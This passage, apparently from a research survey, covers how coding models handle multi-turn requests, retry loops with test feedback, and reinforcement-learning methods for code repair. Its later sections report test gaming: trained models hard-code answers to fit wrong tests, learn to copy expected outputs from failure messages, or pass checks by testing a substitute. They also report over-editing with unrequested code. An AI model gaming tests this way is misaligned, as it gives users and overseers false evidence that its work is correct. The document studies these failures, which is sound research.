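A conversation makes the prompt longer, and models often do worse with long prompts. Rawal and colleagues tested whether length explains the lower scores in conversations by replacing the first two turns with requests from unrelated tasks, using the SecCodePLT part of the benchmark. These prompts were about twice as long as the expansion prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 56.8% of the tasks as single requests, 58.0% after two unrelated turns and 38.7% as expansions. Some smaller open models scored lower after unrelated turns (Qwen3 8B lost about six points), but they lost more on real conversations.

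The rewritten requests might also be harder to follow than the originals, or leave something out. To check for this, a second control joins the three turns of an expansion into one long prompt, which the model answers once.

| Model | Original request | Three turns in one prompt | Expansion conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8 | 51.8 | 38.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5 | 49.8 | 38.9 |
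| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 49.6 | 36.4 |

The longer wording accounts for three to five points, roughly a fifth to a quarter of each model's drop. The rest appears only when the model has to write code after each turn and build on it later. The two prompts ask for the same things, so the most likely cause is the code the model wrote before it knew the final request. İşcan's small models had a related problem when their prompts contained a failed program, although the earlier code in a conversation may be correct.

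Models seem to solve fewer tasks in conversations with more turns. Of 50 tasks, o4-mini solved 27 as single requests, 24 in three turns and 19 in ten. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined, but by only two tasks each between three turns and ten, so 50 tasks are too few to estimate a trend.

### Retrying with the benchmark's own tests

Rawal and colleagues then let Aider retry on the SecCodePLT tasks, given as single requests and as expansions. After Aider wrote its program, a script ran the ground-truth tests and returned the logs, and Aider could regenerate the code once or up to three times. The tests apply only to the finished function, so in a conversation the feedback can only have come after the third request. The table shows the correct-and-secure rate in percent.

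| Model in Aider | Single, no retry | Single, one retry | Single, up to three | Expansion, no retry | Expansion, one retry | Expansion, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.2 | 94.7 | 98.9 | 37.8 | 78.1 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 32.6 | 72.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 19.5 | 76.4 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 78.2 | 84.3 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 60.2 |

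The first retry raised expansion scores by 19 to 57 points. In a separate experiment without tests, a written warning describing the likely weakness in the last request raised expansion scores by at most five points for four models, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell slightly.

Retries also closed most of the gap between the two kinds of task for o3, Claude and Gemini, which all reasoned at length before answering. Before any retry, expansions scored 29 to 35 points below single requests. After three retries, the gap was five to eight points for those three models, but still 24 points for GPT-4o, which did not reason at length.

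Raising the limit from one retry to three added four to six points on single requests and 12 to 21 points on expansions. The larger gain on expansions does not mean that later retries work better in conversations, because the gain also depends on how many failures were left to fix. The next table shows the share of remaining failures fixed at each stage, in percent.

| Model | Single, retry 1 | Single, retries 2 and 3 | Expansion, retry 1 | Expansion, retries 2 and 3 |
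|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84 | 79 | 65 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83 | 87 | 60 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 49 | 71 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 28 | 26 | 26 |

The first retry fixed 51% to 84% of the failures on single requests and 26% to 71% on expansions, and every model fixed a smaller share on expansions. For Gemini and GPT-4o, the second and third retries together fixed about the same share of the remaining failures on both kinds of task. For o3 and Claude, they fixed a somewhat smaller share on expansions. These later retries added more points on expansions only because the first retry had left more failures to fix.

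The columns for retries 2 and 3 cover two rounds, so their rates are not directly comparable with those for retry 1. If both rounds had fixed the same share of the remaining failures, o3 would have repaired about 54% of single-request failures and about 42% of expansion failures in each round. Under that assumption, the rate per round fell after the first retry in all eight comparisons, as expected when the easier tasks are fixed first.

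#### Were security tests in the loop?

The paper calls the feedback "ground-truth unit tests" and does not specify whether they included the security tests, but the scores show that they must have. Of o3's first programs on single requests, 67.2% were correct and secure, and another 21.8% were correct but insecure. Programs in the second group pass every functional test, so a loop that ran only functional tests would never have revised them, and the correct-and-secure rate could not have risen above 78.2%. It reached 94.7% after one retry. The other three models also exceeded the equivalent limits, GPT-4o more narrowly, with 78.2% against a limit of 70.8%.

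#### How far the numbers carry

The same tests supplied the feedback and graded the result, so the rates are upper bounds on the share of programs that were correct and secure. SecTDD's hidden tests showed that a program can pass every visible test and still be insecure, so a score of 99% does not show that the programs are safe.

Rawal and colleagues also did not compare retrying with any other method, such as giving the agent the tests at the start or letting it write several new programs with the same budget. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from reading the requirements in the tests.

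For Gemini, some of the gain probably came from fixing edits that had failed to apply. It solved 36.4% of the expansions when it answered directly but only 19.5% in Aider. Without reasoning, it scored 7.0% on expansions when it wrote its changes in Aider as search-and-replace blocks, and 31.7% when it rewrote the whole file each time. It often failed in all three attempts to produce an edit that applied. A test run then shows that the new code is missing, which is easy for the model to fix.

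Rawal and colleagues call their study preliminary. It covers one agent and one kind of conversation, and stronger models have since replaced all four that it used. The newest models on the project page's leaderboard are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and the leaderboard contains no retry results.

### Testing after every request

A tool could also run tests after every request, not only at the end as in MT-Sec, and catch a mistake before the next request builds on it. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 542 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each task became a conversation of eight turns. The first request was for the original function, and the rest were always in this order: input checks, support for more types of input, caching, a new feature, a rewrite as a class, logging, and a faster algorithm.

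After each turn, a script reran the original tests and recorded the share that passed. Without feedback, this share fell for all six models, from 90.2% to 72.4% for GPT-4o and from 76.1% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the six lost the most at the second or third turn. Four annotators classified a sample of 384 failures. The most common single fault was an input check that rejected valid input. Overall, 55.7% of the failures came from new code that conflicted with earlier requirements, and only 21.1% came from requirements that the model had forgotten or half remembered. This agrees with MT-Sec's controls, where conversation length also explained little.

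Ma and colleagues then tried two remedies with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. One was a recap of all earlier requirements at the start of every new request. The other, the verification gate, works like this:

1. After each turn, a script runs the original tests on the new program.
2. If a smaller share passes than after the previous turn, the gate rejects the program.
3. The model receives the number of failed tests, the last working program and the current request, and tries once more.
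4. The new program replaces the rejected one if it passes at least as many tests. Otherwise the rejected one stays.

The table shows the average share of the original tests that passed, in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3, turn 1 | DeepSeek-V3, turn 8 | Llama 3.1 8B, turn 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 31.6 |
| Recap | 91.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 35.8 |
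| Gate | 91.1 | 87.9 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| Both | 90.5 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 42.3 |

The gate raised DeepSeek's final score by 12.1 points, but 3.5 of those points were already there at turn 1, before the gate could act. Ma and colleagues attribute the different starting points to random variation in the model's answers. Compared with its score at turn 1, DeepSeek lost 11.8 points without a remedy, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the gate, so the gate prevented most of the loss and the recap almost none of it. For Llama, the gate added 15.7 points, and adding the recap made the gate less effective.

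The gate is more like starting again than repair. The retry prompt contains only a count, with no failing test or error message, and directs the model back to code that worked. Ma and colleagues did not test a second attempt without the rollback, so the benefit of the rollback itself is unknown.

A larger problem is that the tests cover only the first request. If a model ignored the request for caching and returned its previous program unchanged, it would pass the gate and lose no points. The scores therefore show that the gate protects old behaviour, but not that the model did the new work. The gate also uses the grading tests, as the retry experiment in MT-Sec did.

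### When nobody reports the failure

Coding agents can test their own work, but their tests may not replace outside feedback. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten agents extended software features in up to ten stages without outside test results. After a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time, and the tests they wrote rarely covered earlier stages.

Such errors also make later requests harder. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 projects of 5 to 15 requests each. Tests checked every requirement still in force, and a run ended at its first failure, with no chance to repair. Each agent had four attempts per project, and a request counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The pass rate fell from 46.7% at the first request to 21.3% at the fifth and 7.7% at the tenth.

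This measure is almost bound to fall with each request, because a run that fails one gets no credit for later ones. Shen and colleagues therefore added a second condition, in which a script installed a correct solution to all the earlier requests and the agent had one attempt at the next. In that condition, the pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from the third request to the eighth. The later requests were therefore not much harder in themselves, and the difficulty was in reaching them with a working project.

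Shen and colleagues also report that when agents started from the correct solution, they could solve 57.0% of the requests they had failed. This figure does not reliably show how many failures a restart would fix. It probably includes requests that an agent never reached, and if so, it largely measures how well agents do from a clean start. The share was 15.0% at the first request, where both conditions begin from the same state, so those successes can only reflect chance. Shen and colleagues suggest restarting from a clean workspace but did not test it.

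### Failure reports in larger projects

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes FeatureLoop, the closest counterpart with current models to the MT-Sec retry experiment. The benchmark has 61 tasks of two to eight stages each, taken from 34 real code repositories. Twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on every task in three ways. In the first, the agent received the full specification at once. In the second, it received the requests one stage at a time. The third was like the second, except that after a failed stage the agent received a report of what did not work and could revise its code up to twice. The final checks were the same in all three. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

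| Model | Full specification | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |

Splitting the work into stages helped in FeatureLoop but hurt in MT-Sec, possibly because the tasks differ. A FeatureLoop task is a large change, and each stage gives the agent another full session for part of it. Its stages all lead toward one goal, while the early turns in MT-Sec often ask for a different function that the model later has to rework. FeatureLoop's evaluator also left out any request that the current code already met, so a new request was a sign to the agent that something was missing.

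In FeatureLoop, failure reports added another 12.5 points on average, but only 15.4% of the stages that failed after the first response were fully correct within two revisions. In MT-Sec, a single retry repaired 26% to 71% of older models' failed expansions, but those were short functions and the agent received the test logs. FeatureLoop agents worked on large projects and received complaints like a user's. To recover, they had to satisfy every requirement so far and pass the project's existing tests. When an agent repaired one requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had once worked, 11.4% failed at a later check.

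Final scores rose by more than these repairs would suggest, presumably because an agent can finish incomplete work while handling a later request. The extra sessions may also have helped. Reports raised token use by 47.2%, and Feng and colleagues did not test agents that had the same extra tokens but no reports.

In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either did not check what the user would actually do or tested a substitute. In one type of case, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service kept using the old code.

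The models differed most in how they reached their scores. GPT-6 Astra and Hy3 each completed only two more tasks with failure reports than without them. Astra gained little because it had few failures left to fix, and Hy3 because it made little use of the reports it received, an average of four per task. Grok 4.6 completed 16 more tasks with the reports. It recovered from failed stages more often than any other model, but it also broke working features most often.

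## Training models on test results

A retry loop doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Once a task ends, the model keeps nothing from its failed tests, so it won't get better at repairing programs. Training can improve its repairs by adjusting the parameters. The aim is to make a repair more likely to succeed than a fresh program.

### From a test result to a reward

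The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes programs for a training problem, a script runs the tests, and the result becomes a number called the reward. An algorithm then changes the parameters to make programs with high rewards more likely. Formally, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

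where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a program that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes for it, and $R$ is the reward.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways to compute $R$. A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. In the odd-numbers exercise, the wrong program `sum(lst[::2])` passes two of the three example tests, so its binary reward is 0 and its pass-rate reward is 0.67. The model learns nothing from the binary reward on a hard problem where all its programs fail. The pass-rate reward works better there, but it also encourages programs like this one, which ignores the word "odd" in the task.

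Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, point out that rewards from running tests can also be slow to compute and misleading. A reward from a tool that checks code without running it improved three of their four models and cut training time by up to half for some models.

### RLEF, step by step

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, turned the retry loop itself into a training exercise. The name stands for reinforcement learning with execution feedback. The work is now history, since it used Meta's Llama 3 models, but later methods still respond to its design. Each training run works like this:

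1. The model receives a contest problem from CodeContests and writes a program.
2. A script runs the problem's public tests, which are the visible tests of the loop. Many problems have only one.
3. If a public test fails, the script adds the failure to the conversation, with the input, the expected output and the actual output. The model then tries again, with at most three attempts in all.
4. When the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the script also runs the private tests on the last program. The reward is 1 if the program passes everything and −1 if it fails any test. Any attempt without valid code costs 0.2.
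5. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the model.

The private tests count toward the reward because a model rewarded only on the public tests could learn to copy the expected output from the failure message into its next program.

PPO updates a model according to whether a reward was better or worse than expected. A second model, the value model, predicts the reward from the conversation so far, and the actual reward minus this prediction is the advantage. If the value model gives a problem a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$. If the last program then passes, the advantage is 1.4, and PPO makes the model's answers in that run more likely. If it fails, the advantage is −0.6, and PPO makes them less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

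The reward doesn't shrink with later attempts, so a failed first program that leads to a correct third one earns as much credit as a first program that passes.

Gehring and colleagues trained on about 12,700 problems. Each run took roughly 20 hours, using 288 graphics processors for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,304 for the 70-billion one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when a model could write up to three programs and submit one. The model either wrote three programs from scratch or wrote one and retried up to twice. GPT-4o, which they did not train, is included for comparison.

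| Benchmark and model | Before RLEF, fresh | Before RLEF, retries | After RLEF, fresh | After RLEF, retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 | not trained | not trained |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
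| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 82.8 | 80.7 | not trained | not trained |
| MBPP+, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| MBPP+, Llama 3.1 70B | 66.9 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 68.8 | 71.7 | not trained | not trained |

Gehring and colleagues conclude that models without this training rarely benefit from feedback at a fixed budget. "Rarely" is a little strong, because retrying beat fresh sampling in five of the nine comparisons, though never by more than 3.3 points. On CodeContests, the gap was at most 1.3 points in either direction, which fits the earlier evidence that repair without this training often does worse than resampling.

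After training, retrying beat fresh sampling on CodeContests by 6.3 points for the 8B model and 9.8 points for the 70B model. Part of the 8B model's gap comes from a drop in its fresh-sampling score, from 11.8% to 9.7%, whereas the 70B model improved with both methods.

Training helped less with larger budgets. With 100 generations and ten submissions, it raised the 70B model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the programs less varied, which matters more when a model can make many attempts. Before training, the 8B model generally did best with independent programs. After training, both models did best with up to five attempts per run, and allowing ten brought no further benefit at the same budget.

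Training the models on good examples did not work nearly as well. The researchers collected 313,639 successful conversations from the untrained 70B model and trained both models to imitate their final answers. On the test problems, the 8B model's score fell from 10.5% to 10.0% and the 70B model's from 27.5% to 27.2%.

### Whether the trained models used the feedback

A trained model could do better on retries just by making more varied guesses. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with the results of running a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when the model's program passed the real public tests.

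With this random feedback, the trained models repaired far fewer errors. Their pass@1 fell, and it fell further when they had more attempts. Pass@10 dropped only slightly, because ten runs of varied guesses often include a correct program. Training therefore taught the models both to use the failure message and to vary their attempts. Before training, they often resubmitted identical programs, and afterwards they made larger changes between attempts.

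Another control removed the feedback during training. The 8B model then solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% after full training and 10.5% before any training. But this control also made the model write three programs every time, even when an earlier one passed the public tests. A wrong third program could therefore replace a correct first one.

### Can the next attempt always recover?

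When a model gets a single reward at the end of a run, the training algorithm has to determine which attempt earned it. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that code generation doesn't need this step. Earlier attempts don't affect whether a new program is correct, so the next attempt can be right however bad the last one was. They call this one-step recoverability. Chess doesn't have this property, because an early blunder can lose the game no matter what the player does afterwards.

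In formal terms, $V^*(s)$ is the best reward available from situation $s$, which consists of the problem and all earlier attempts with their feedback. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best reward available after writing program $a$ in that situation. The cost of a poor choice is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = R(x,a) - \max_{a'} R(x,a').$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, this value, $A^*$, lies between −1 and 0, so a bad program never reduces the total reward by more than one attempt can earn. Jain and colleagues write the condition as $A^* \le 1$, which is true of any task because no choice can beat the best one. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the useful version, $-1 \le A^* \le 0$.

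If the property holds, each attempt can be treated as a separate problem of writing the best next program given the history so far. Training can then rely on imitation instead of exploring whole sequences of attempts. If the model imitates an expert with error $\epsilon$ over $T$ attempts, its total loss grows at most in proportion to $\epsilon T$, whereas it can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$ in tasks where one mistake leads to others.

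The method that Jain and colleagues built on this idea, μCode, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to three times, with feedback from the public tests.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns from the test results to score programs.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program from all the attempts so far.
4. The first model learns to write that program in response to every recorded history of the problem, including histories full of failures.

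With 1 billion parameters, μCode solved 35.4% of HumanEval within three attempts, compared with 33.5% for a model trained only on successful runs and 29.3% for the untrained model. With 8 billion parameters, μCode did better than the untrained model on MBPP (62.3% against 58.9%) but worse on HumanEval (57.9% against 60.4%). When each model wrote five programs per attempt and a verifier helped choose among them, the 8B models scored within about two percentage points of one another on both benchmarks. Jain and colleagues had only 374 training problems and acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger models.

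The recoverability claim is about an ideal model, which already knows the correct program and so never needs a failed test. Real models do need failed tests, and they can get stuck on their own failed program or a misreading of the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single step may not be enough when the model lacks information, receives misleading feedback, or has misunderstood the problem.

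Their own method, COBALT, keeps the single-step training but drops the verifier. A reference model attempts each problem in 16 separate runs, and the researchers keep only runs that contain at least one correct program. They cut these runs into partial histories, and the model being trained writes only the next program for each. This training raised Qwen3 8B's score after eight retry rounds on 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems from 32.3% to 38.5%.

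On a separate set of contest problems, the gain was larger where the reference model had recovered more often. The model rose from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where between a quarter and half of the reference runs had contained a correct program, but only from 2.1% to 7.9% where fewer than a quarter had.

### Credit for useful failures

*MURPHY* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of a failed program, treating it as valuable if its error message makes a later repair possible. The method builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which replaces PPO's value model with a comparison inside a group. The model writes several programs for the same prompt, and each program's advantage is

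$$\hat{A}(u) = \frac{r(u) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the rewards of the whole group.

In MURPHY, the model writes eight programs for a problem and then eight repairs for each program that fails, up to 64 repairs in total. Each program or repair first gets a reward equal to the share of tests it passes. The method then adjusts each failed program's reward using the rewards of its repairs. In the version that did best, the failed program gets the highest reward among its own and those of its repairs.

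Suppose a program passes 20% of the tests, and of its eight repairs, one passes everything and the other seven each pass 20%. Taking the maximum raises the failed program's reward from 0.2 to 1, while averaging the program's own reward with the mean of its repairs raises it only to 0.25. Taking the maximum worked better, by about one point for Qwen3 1.7B and five to ten points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

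This table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3 4B solved after different kinds of training. In plain multi-attempt GRPO, every attempt in a run receives the run's final reward.

| Training | Medium, one attempt | Medium, up to five | Hard, one attempt | Hard, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 61.7 | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| Plain multi-attempt GRPO | 47.9 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
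| μCode | 52.8 | 63.2 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| MURPHY | 51.1 | 67.6 | 14.3 | 24.3 |

MURPHY had the highest score with five attempts, but much of its lead over the untrained model was already there on the first attempt. On medium problems, it led by 5.8 points with one attempt and 5.9 with five. On hard problems, its lead grew from 3.6 to 5.1 points. Of the medium problems that the first attempt didn't solve, the untrained model solved 30% on retries and MURPHY solved 34%. On hard problems, the shares were 9% and 12%. Although the method was meant to improve repair, training improved repair a little and first programs more.

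A possible drawback of taking the maximum is that a bad first program with one successful repair gets the same reward as a program that passes at once. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, warns that rewarding the last or best attempt encourages weaker first attempts and heavy reliance on feedback. Its reward is therefore based mainly on the first attempt, with later ones as supplementary evidence. MURPHY's training did not weaken first attempts, which were at least as good as the untrained models' on every benchmark. RLEF's training may have weakened first attempts in its 8B model, which scored lower with fresh programs, but less varied programs would also explain that drop.

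### Trained models and wrong tests

Teaching a model to rely on test feedback does harm when a test is wrong. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems and left the other tests correct. They then ran the usual revision loop and had GPT-5 count the revisions that changed a program to fit a wrong test.

Training increased the number of these revisions from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. More than half of Qwen3's 855 revisions hard-coded answers for particular inputs. Some of the increase may come from the trained models starting with more correct programs that they could break. The pass rates of two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also fell over the rounds.

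Adding wrong test results to the training data reduced the count for Qwen3 from 855 to 85, and the model's pass rate over eight retry rounds rose by 2.8 points instead of falling by 5.6. But the model also became less likely to act on correct feedback, and its score on LiveCodeBench dropped slightly.

Another remedy is to train the model that writes the tests. Tao and colleagues first trained their test writer to imitate a stronger model's work on real repositories. They then used GRPO to reward tests that captured the issue and could tell correct patches from wrong ones. Among runs whose tests earned the same reward, they halved the reward for any that took over eight steps more than the shortest.

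### Over-editing and imagined bugs

The reward in all these methods depends only on whether the final program passes its tests, so a one-character fix and a complete rewrite get the same reward, even though the rewrite takes a person longer to review.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (*When Models Edit Too Much*, 2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 BigCodeBench solutions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One bug needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Its program passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Over-editing was common among the strongest models. Asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it by about a third and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points.

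That study measures over-editing but doesn't show where it comes from. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *QiMeng-PRepair* that training can cause it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to repair programs, rewarding only correctness. On Python repairs, the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share of repairs that passed and changed no more code than the reference fix fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. On Verilog, a language for designing chips, the pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, while that share fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

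*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a second side effect, which is that training can make a model more likely to edit programs that are already correct. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 5,274 programs, each with a one-line bug. The model received the program and its description but no failure message, and the tests were used only to compute the reward. Training raised the pass rate on 1,205 new buggy programs from 36.5% to 55.1%. But when the researchers asked the model to fix 1,512 correct programs, the trained model left only 19.3% of them unchanged, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model.

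The evidence that this training makes edits larger is weaker than the paper suggests. The average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines during training, but on the new programs the trained 4B and 9B models changed fewer lines than their untrained versions (13.8 against 15.3 for the 4B model). The share of changed lines that were necessary fell at all three model sizes. The trained models changed more of the correct programs but broke fewer of them, which means many of the extra edits were unnecessary but caused no test failures.

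### Rewarding only the edits that were needed

The obvious remedy is to penalise large edits. Ke and colleagues did this only when enough of the programs in a group were correct, so that the penalty would not discourage the model from making repairs. The method worked well on their benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues object that the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it works. In their data, the correlation between small edits and passing was only about 0.13, so a size penalty can conflict with the test reward. When they trained the 4B model with Ke and colleagues' method, it passed 53.3% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the test reward alone.

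PreciseCoder instead checks which edits did useful work. Each training program comes with a reference repair. For each fault, a script replaces the reference fix with the model's edit at that place, keeps the reference fixes for any other faults, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for fixing that fault. The script also looks for the smallest part of the edit that still fixes it. With $m$ faults and $\ell$ edited lines,

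$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{faults fixed}}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{edited lines that were needed}}{\ell}.$$

The number of needed lines for a fault cannot be much larger than the length of the reference fix. Recall is 1 for a program that passes all the tests. Precision and recall are combined into an F1 score, $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. The test result and the F1 score are then scaled separately, and the reward is two thirds test result and one third F1.

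Suppose the model repairs the odd-numbers function by changing `lst[1::2]` to `lst[0::2]` and also adds four lines that check the input. Only one of the five edited lines was needed, so precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Before scaling, the reward is 0.78, compared with 1 for the one-line fix and 0 for a program that fixes nothing.

The table shows results for the smallest and largest models that Zhan and colleagues trained, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All figures except the number of lines are percentages.

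| Model and reward | Buggy programs fixed | Lines edited | Edited lines that were needed | Correct programs untouched | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 36.5 | 15.3 | 35.8 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, tests only | 55.1 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 48.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 72.9 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
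| Qwen3.6-27B, tests only | 76.3 | 7.9 | 43.2 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 2.6 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1 | 4.1 | 61.5 | 48.0 | 9.3 |

The 4B model fixed as many bugs as it did when trained with the test reward alone, but edited less than a quarter as many lines. It also left 48.0% of the correct programs untouched, although its training had never included a correct program. The model seems to edit less because it checks more. A 9B model trained the same way made 27.6 guesses about possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 10.8 after training on tests alone. It left correct code alone most often when it had rejected many such guesses.

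GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 6.8 percentage points more of the buggy programs than the trained 27B model and did slightly better on correct code. The 27B model made smaller edits, and a larger share of its edited lines were needed. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol their trained 9B model's written reasoning for each task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's edited lines that were needed rose by 4.6 points to 66.1%, and its pass rate rose by 1.2 points to 87.3%.

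The training bugs were inserted deliberately, each with a known repair, and the reward depends on having that repair. A model's own failed program seldom has a reference repair, and if its approach is wrong, no small edit will fix it.

The habit carried over to some larger tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model trained with PreciseCoder solved 32.7% of the issues, compared with 28.1% after training on tests alone and 25.9% without training. For the 27B model, PreciseCoder's lead over test-only training was 1.3 points, or about six tasks, which could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also ran the 27B agents on repositories that already contained the official fix. The untrained model broke 11.0% of them, compared with 13.1% for the model trained on tests alone and 8.9% for the PreciseCoder model.
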